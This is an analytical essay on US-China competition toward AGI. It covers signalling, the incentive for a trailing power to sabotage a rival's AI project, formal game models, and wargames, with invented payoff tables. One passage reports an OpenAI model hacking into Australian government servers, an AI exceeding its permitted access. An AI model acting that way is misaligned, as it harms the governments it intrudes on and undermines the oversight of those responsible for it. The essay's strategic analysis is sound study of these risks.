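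Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The most concrete reported result was an agreement between them that a human being should be involved in any major military operation. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the agreement the next day, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

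In public, Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI risks, while Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". They were warm in their own meeting. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi, "we are never going to have a problem", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This is the kind of vivid personal assurance that Yarhi-Milo found leaders overvalue, and it covers only the time that both men are in office.

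The incident channel may prove more useful. In 1950 Zhou had to reach Washington through an ambassador the Americans distrusted, and a direct line would at least remove that excuse for ignoring a warning. Its value depends on details the two governments still had to settle before Shenzhen. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, China specialist Paul Triolo pointed out that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents.

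A good communication channel could help the two governments clear up an accident, but it would not stop either from exaggerating its stakes, because it would mainly carry words.

### Acts that would reveal more than words

An act shows that Beijing is frightened only if the loss it imposes on Beijing falls within a certain range. Suppose a step would raise the chance that Washington stops its project by 30 percentage points, and that Beijing otherwise ends up second. If Beijing is frightened and values second place at −80, the step is worth 0.3 × 80, or 24, to it. If it expects to catch up and values second place at −15, the step is worth only 4.5. Beijing would therefore accept a loss between 4.5 and 24 only if it were frightened. It would accept a smaller loss, such as that from a warning or a hotline, in either case, and would never accept one above 24.

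Beijing could take such a loss at once, for example by cutting exports that its own economy depends on. Political scientists call this sinking costs. Or it could tie its hands by having Xi promise publicly to act if an American company fully automated its AI research. Xi would lose nothing if Washington complied, but a great deal if the company went ahead and he did nothing. China has often preferred informal sanctions that it can plausibly deny, as Chubb and colleagues note. Such sanctions are safer for Beijing but reveal less about its resolve.

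Even an expensive show of force can be an ambiguous sign of resolve. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea and simulated a blockade. Some foreign observers concluded that China was ready to use force, while others noted that it had let the visit go ahead after threatening dire consequences.

China's chip purchases are also hard to interpret. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy under American licences, and Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own. A government that thought the next two years would decide its future should want every chip it could get, so the low orders suggest that Beijing expects a long race. But Beijing could also be so worried about American power that it refuses to depend on American hardware.

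Washington's actions are better evidence of how much it values its lead in AI than of why it does. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures. The administration evidently cares about its lead, since it imposed the rule just before a friendly summit. But the rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, and Trump suggested the same week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years. He would be unlikely to offer that if he literally believed that whoever wins AI wins.

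Beijing could learn more about American motives by offering a pause that bound both countries. Suppose Washington sees an 80% chance of staying ahead if the race continues and a 20% chance that China overtakes. The two versions of Washington below want the lead for different reasons:

| | Staying ahead | Being overtaken | Value of racing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington wants dominance | +40 | −10 | +30 |
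| Washington fears being overtaken | +5 | −60 | −8 |

If a joint pause is worth 0 to both, the fearful Washington accepts it and the ambitious one refuses. But this test works only with good verification. If the fearful Washington thought there was more than about a 13% chance that China would cheat and overtake, it would value the pause less than racing on and would also refuse. Beijing might then mistake Washington's fear for ambition.

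Sabotage is the most drastic way for Beijing to show its alarm, and Hendrycks and Khoja count this signal among the benefits of small attacks. But an attack can also change its target's resolve, as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor changed Americans' willingness to fight. If Washington felt that stopping under attack was a humiliation worth −20, its critical risk would rise from 0.29 to 0.43. There seem to be no surveys asking Americans or Chinese whether they would support attacking a rival's AI project, or retaliating for such an attack, so nobody knows how large this effect would be.

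Washington would also have to be sure that Beijing had ordered the attack. During Xi's September visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), observes that the incident raised the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without any political decision behind them. Washington might mistake a Chinese agent's accidental intrusion into an American laboratory's network for sabotage, or mistake sabotage for an accident. If Beijing meant a small attack as a warning, it would have to admit responsibility so that Washington understood it, and that would make retaliation much easier to justify.

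## How the balance changes as the lead grows, or if the roles reverse

Each government would have to keep reassessing the other's stakes, because the stakes will change as AI improves. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of CNAS divides the race into four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is about to achieve it, in the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. He warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't observe its arrival.

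### The two threats in each phase

While both states are still pursuing AGI, neither threat is very convincing. Chinese leaders can hope to catch up, so they have little reason to risk a war over any particular American model. They would also struggle to choose a target, since several American companies train frontier models and wrecking one company's work would leave the others running. Washington's threat to retaliate is also doubtful, because one ruined training run is hardly worth a war. Still, Beijing could do damage fairly easily if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that most AI companies have poor security.

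Beijing's threat to interfere and Washington's threat to retaliate both become more believable once the United States is close to its goal in AI. TIME calls this "a national security emergency" for the leader's rivals. Beijing could no longer count on having years to catch up, and Washington could see for itself how much Beijing had to fear. One project, or a few, would probably matter far more than the rest. But after working towards this goal for years, Washington would also be readier to punish anyone who interfered.

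China has the most to fear when the United States has AGI and it does not, but that may also be when it is least able to act. A finished system can run wherever its owner has enough chips, so an attacker would have to hit many sites. The system could also look for intruders and repair software flaws faster than human staff can. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient in any case, and doing so would make China's opportunity to attack start shrinking sooner.

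AGI might also make a clash less frightening for its owner, for example by improving missile defences. If a clash were then worth −40 to Washington instead of −100, Washington's critical risk would rise from 0.29 to 40/80, or 0.50. That is still below Beijing's 0.80 in the base case. But if the same weapons made a clash twice as bad for China, at −200, Beijing's critical risk would fall to 80/200, or 0.40, and Washington would be the more resolute side. A large enough lead could therefore reverse the balance of resolve just when the trailing power was most afraid.

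Even after building AGI, the United States might take a while to secure a permanent advantage, because it would still have to put the system to use. China could use that time to attack the factories and military programmes that depended on the system, or to finish its own AGI. If China got AGI before the United States had secured that advantage, it would have much less to fear and little reason to threaten sabotage.

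### When the sabotage threat is strongest

Beijing's incentive to attack depends on what it would lose by yielding, multiplied by the chance that the attack works. As AGI approaches, the loss rises and the chance of success probably falls, so the incentive should be greatest somewhere between the early and late phases. The table below uses invented numbers for the first three phases. As before, second place is worth −80 to Beijing if it is permanent and −15 if it is temporary, and Washington gains 40 by prevailing and loses nothing by yielding.

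| | Both pursuing AGI | US on the cusp | Only the US has AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance Beijing gives to permanent subordination | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| Beijing's loss from yielding | 21.5 | 54 | 76.75 |
| Chance that an attack works | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Average gain from attacking | 12.9 | 27 | 7.7 |
| Value of a clash to Beijing / Washington | −100 / −100 | −100 / −100 | −200 / −40 |
| Beijing's critical risk | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
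| Washington's critical risk | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

If Beijing loses 20 to retaliation and damaged relations each time it attacks, attacking is worthwhile only when the United States is on the cusp. That is also the only one of the three phases in which Beijing has the higher critical risk.

The answer changes with different numbers. If the chance of success had already fallen to 30% when the United States was on the cusp, the average gain would be about 16, and Beijing would never attack. If the chance started at 95%, an attack in the first phase would gain just over 20, and Beijing might as well act early. The general pattern seems fairly robust, but the timing depends on how quickly American defences improve, which is hard to predict.

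Beijing would also have trouble telling which phase it was in. On these figures, an attack leaves it about 7 better off if the United States is about to reach AGI and about 7 worse off if AGI is still distant. If those are the only two possibilities, Beijing should attack only if it puts the chance that AGI is imminent above about 50%. A false rumour that raised its estimate from 30% to 60% could start a war over a project that was years from success. Good American secrecy could keep the estimate at 30% until it was too late to act.

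Washington therefore has an incentive to hide its progress, but if Beijing suspects this, it will find every American project more alarming. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), about the strategy he proposed with Karl Mueller, David Frelinger says that misunderstandings are likely during the transition because so much depends on expectations about the future. Sarah Kreps similarly argues, in the collection she wrote with colleagues, that the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI.

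Stokes wants Washington to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best systems. If China got better at tracking, it would be less likely to attack a harmless project. But it could also choose the best moment to attack a dangerous one, so Washington might not welcome the improvement.

### What the formal models assume

Several researchers have modelled the race as a game between two players. Their conclusions range from mutual sabotage to mutual restraint, mostly because they allow the players different moves and make different assumptions about finishing second.

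Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse than if they had cooperated. Root finds that cooperation would give the highest economic growth and that the equilibrium is nevertheless mutual sabotage. Payoffs with this structure could look as follows, with invented numbers for what one country gets:

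| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 30 | 0 |
| It sabotages | 40 | 10 |

Sabotage is better by 10 in both columns, so both countries choose it and get 10 each instead of 30. This result holds only if sabotage does little harm to the saboteur. If retaliation lowered the saboteur's payoff by 15, the second row would become 25 and −5, and both countries would cooperate. The two countries also have identical payoffs in this example, so neither is more resolute, and they sabotage each other without either testing the other's resolve.

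Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the competition more unstable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. A plausible explanation is that AGI's arrival may end the game, leaving no later round in which to punish cheating. In Root's final version, the players also face accumulating risks from misuse, misalignment or proliferation, which can make cooperation possible.

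In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. The model does not include sabotage. Exactly one country gets AGI first, but the other also benefits by adopting the technology later.

A simplified version shows how the expected harm from rushing matters. First place is worth 40 and second place 10. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 25 on average. If only one accelerates, it wins. An AGI built in a hurry lowers both countries' payoffs by 20, whichever country builds it.

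- If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating gives 40 − 20, or 20, which is less than the 25 from holding back.
- If the rival accelerates, accelerating too gives 25 − 20, or 5, while holding back gives 10 − 20, or −10.

So each country wants to do whatever the other does. Both could hold back or both could race, and a reliable agreement would be enough to keep them both holding back, which is the better outcome. If the risk lowered payoffs by only 10, each country would do better by accelerating even if its rival held back, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

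In this example, the risk deters a country from racing only when its rival is holding back. If the rival is already racing, the country faces the same −20 whether it races or holds back, so the risk doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) builds a theory on this second case. Two players choose when to deploy AGI, second place is worth about zero, and a catastrophe hurts both players equally. "Preemption" here means deploying first, not attacking, and the "leader" is whoever deploys first, which could be the country that is behind today.

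In one example, the first country to deploy AGI has an even chance of controlling it, worth 40 to that country, and an even chance of causing a catastrophe, worth −100 to both countries. Deploying first is then worth 20 − 50, or −30. Waiting for the rival to deploy is worth 0 − 50, or −50, because the risk of catastrophe is the same but the rival gets any benefit. Deploying first is better by 20, even though its expected value is negative. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the values would be −480 and −500, and deploying first would still be better by 20.

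Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries deploy despite an expected loss. This region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In the example, deploying first brings an expected loss whenever the chance of control is below 71%. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, that threshold rises to 96%, and the countries would still deploy. Tan concludes that smaller accidents would not slow the race either. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same argument for general readers and adds that the logic of mutual assured destruction therefore fails.

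This striking result depends heavily on the rival deploying an equally dangerous system if the first country waits. If the rival would also wait, waiting would be worth 0 in the example, and both countries should wait. If the rival would deploy but had an 80% chance of controlling its AGI, waiting would be worth −20, still better than −30. Fearon would also reject the assumption that a nuclear power loses everything by coming second. Neither country in Tan's game can sabotage the other, so a frightened trailing power can respond only by speeding up.

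Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize. In the example, if the winner had to give the loser half, coming first would be no better than coming second, so neither country would have a reason to rush. He also thinks verifying AI research could slow the race at first but would become destabilising in the final sprint.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* examines that last problem. In the first stage of its model, each state decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. In the second, the states repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. Punishment for cheating becomes less effective as AGI seems closer, because less time is left to punish. For example, if cheating gains a state 30 and its rival can then make it lose 5 a month, the threat of punishment deters cheating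 with a year to go, when the losses would total 60, but not with four months to go, when they would total 20.

The paper suggests linking a state's benefits after AGI to its conduct beforehand, so that states could still be punished after AGI arrives. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to honour such a deal. The paper also finds that fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but that preventing states from cheating to come first requires detecting it. Sabotage can take effect immediately, so a trailing power whose other punishments were losing force might turn to it, even if it had earlier preferred a negotiated pause.

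### What players do in games

Exercises with human players can show whether people in the trailing position become more aggressive. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a strategy game in which teams represent governments, including the United States and China, and other key actors in the AI race. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers say this concern has been rising over time. This is only modest support for the view that being behind creates resolve, because "sometimes" could mean rarely or often, and players know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

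RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study the question more directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) explains that it concerns preventive action, meaning cyberattacks, military force or other steps outside normal peacetime statecraft that a competitor might use to slow its rival. Either side might take such action, to secure its own lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first. The researchers want to know:

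- under what conditions competitors resort to it;
- how beliefs about the pace and timing of AI development affect their behaviour and tolerance for risk;
- what stabilises or destabilises the competition.

RAND describes its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they can't settle much yet. The most useful test would have the same people play both the leader and the trailing power, with the same information about how close AGI was. If they accepted more risk whenever they were behind, that would be hard to attribute to their nationality or temperament.

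Another series of RAND games is relevant to the leader's threat to retaliate. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven two-hour games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which people acted as US policymakers. In the scenario, China exploited American anger about AI taking jobs, and the campaign escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack quickly enough to respond.

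The organisers wrote China's attacks into the scenario, so the games are not evidence that Beijing would carry them out. But the games do suggest that an attacker would still have other ways to interfere with a well-defended data centre, and that Washington might be slow to decide whom to punish. If so, the trailing power's opportunity might shrink less than the 10% chance in the table implies.

### If China were about to reach AGI first

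The argument that stakes favour the trailing power implies that the United States would become the more resolute side if China pulled ahead. Swapping the countries in the base case gives Washington a critical risk of 0.80 and Beijing one of 0.29. Stokes's report offers a rough test, because he considers what Washington might do if China were ahead.

He describes several options that vary greatly in danger. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as suggesting sabotage through physical infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, he reasons that states already partly accept cyberattacks as normal conduct short of war. Missiles and bombs are "the final option" and carry the most risk of escalation. Stokes notes that conventional weapons could destroy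 data centres, but that bombing them would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene, though TechRadar's headline makes this sound like a recommendation to bomb China. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that he suggested the government start assessing what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. He also wants Washington to open diplomatic channels with China. His advice to be ready to copy a Chinese AGI makes sense only if the US would still have time to catch up after China built it first.

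So the report is weak evidence that being behind creates resolve. Governments and think tanks routinely plan for attacks that no leader would order, and Stokes does not say how much risk of war Washington should accept. The report does show that an American analyst can take seriously the same kind of sabotage that China would carry out under MAIM, with the roles reversed. In a passage quoted by TechRadar, he writes of sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", which fits China's position today just as well.

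Even if the United States actually attacked after falling behind, the attack would not show how much of its resolve came from that. If Washington had no fear of being overtaken while it was ahead, its critical risk would rise from 0.29 to 0.80 on falling behind. If it already feared this, and valued yielding at −60, its critical risk would rise only from 0.71 to 0.80. It would be equally willing to attack in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how resolved it was while ahead, and the evidence on that is ambiguous.

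A power's beliefs may also matter more than whether it leads or trails. In the exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had to respond to an AGI and on whether they saw an advantage in being first. A trailing power that expected to catch up might do nothing, while a leader that feared losing its monopoly might attack. Burdette and Demelash consider the second case more likely.

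If the roles reversed, the United States would have means of coercion as the trailing power that China lacks now, because it has a larger nuclear arsenal and more influence over the supply of advanced chips. If it then acted more aggressively than China does now, those means might explain the difference as much as any greater fear.

The Chinese reaction to Stokes's report was hostile. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, calls talk of striking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and reminds readers that both countries have nuclear weapons. It adds that if governments can label any country's supercomputers or chip plants a strategic threat, the global digital order will collapse.

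That principle would also forbid Chinese attacks on American data centres. A government that planned to rely openly on the threat of sabotage would have some reason to keep its newspapers from endorsing the principle. The editorial's endorsement therefore fits the view that Beijing still expects to catch up, or even to have its own data centres to protect as a future leader. But an editorial doesn't bind Chinese leaders, who could abandon the principle as soon as it became inconvenient.

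### Russia as the trailing power

Russia has no realistic prospect of competing at the frontier of AI, so it may have a stronger reason for sabotage than China. China's critical risk is low in the first phase of the table because it sees only a 10% chance of permanent subordination. If Russia had no hope of catching up and put that chance at 50%, yielding would be worth −47.5 to it and its critical risk would be 0.48. An attack with a 60% chance of success would gain Russia 28.5 on average, more than the 20 it would lose by attacking. Russia might therefore attack early, while AI projects were still poorly defended and China was content to wait. It could not take Tan's alternative of rushing to deploy first.

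But stopping the American project would not make Russia safe, because China might then get AGI instead. In the base case, a successful attack is worth 0 to the trailing power. If Russia thought Chinese dominance would be as bad as American dominance, and 50% likely after a successful attack, success would be worth −40 and Russia's critical risk would fall from 0.80 to 40/60, or 0.67. If Chinese dominance were 90% likely, the critical risk would fall to 0.29. Russia would have to sabotage both countries' projects, or trust China much more than it trusts the United States.

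Russia also has several times as many nuclear warheads as China, so Fearon's argument that a nuclear power can survive in second place applies more strongly to Russia. And if Moscow thought China would eventually sabotage the American project, it could let China take the risk.

A third country would make the leader's threat to retaliate harder to carry out. Washington might narrow an attack to two suspects without being able to tell which was responsible, and retaliating against the wrong one could start a war. If Russia attacked while the United States was close to a breakthrough, American officials would probably suspect China first, so Beijing might try to restrain Moscow even if it privately welcomed the delay.
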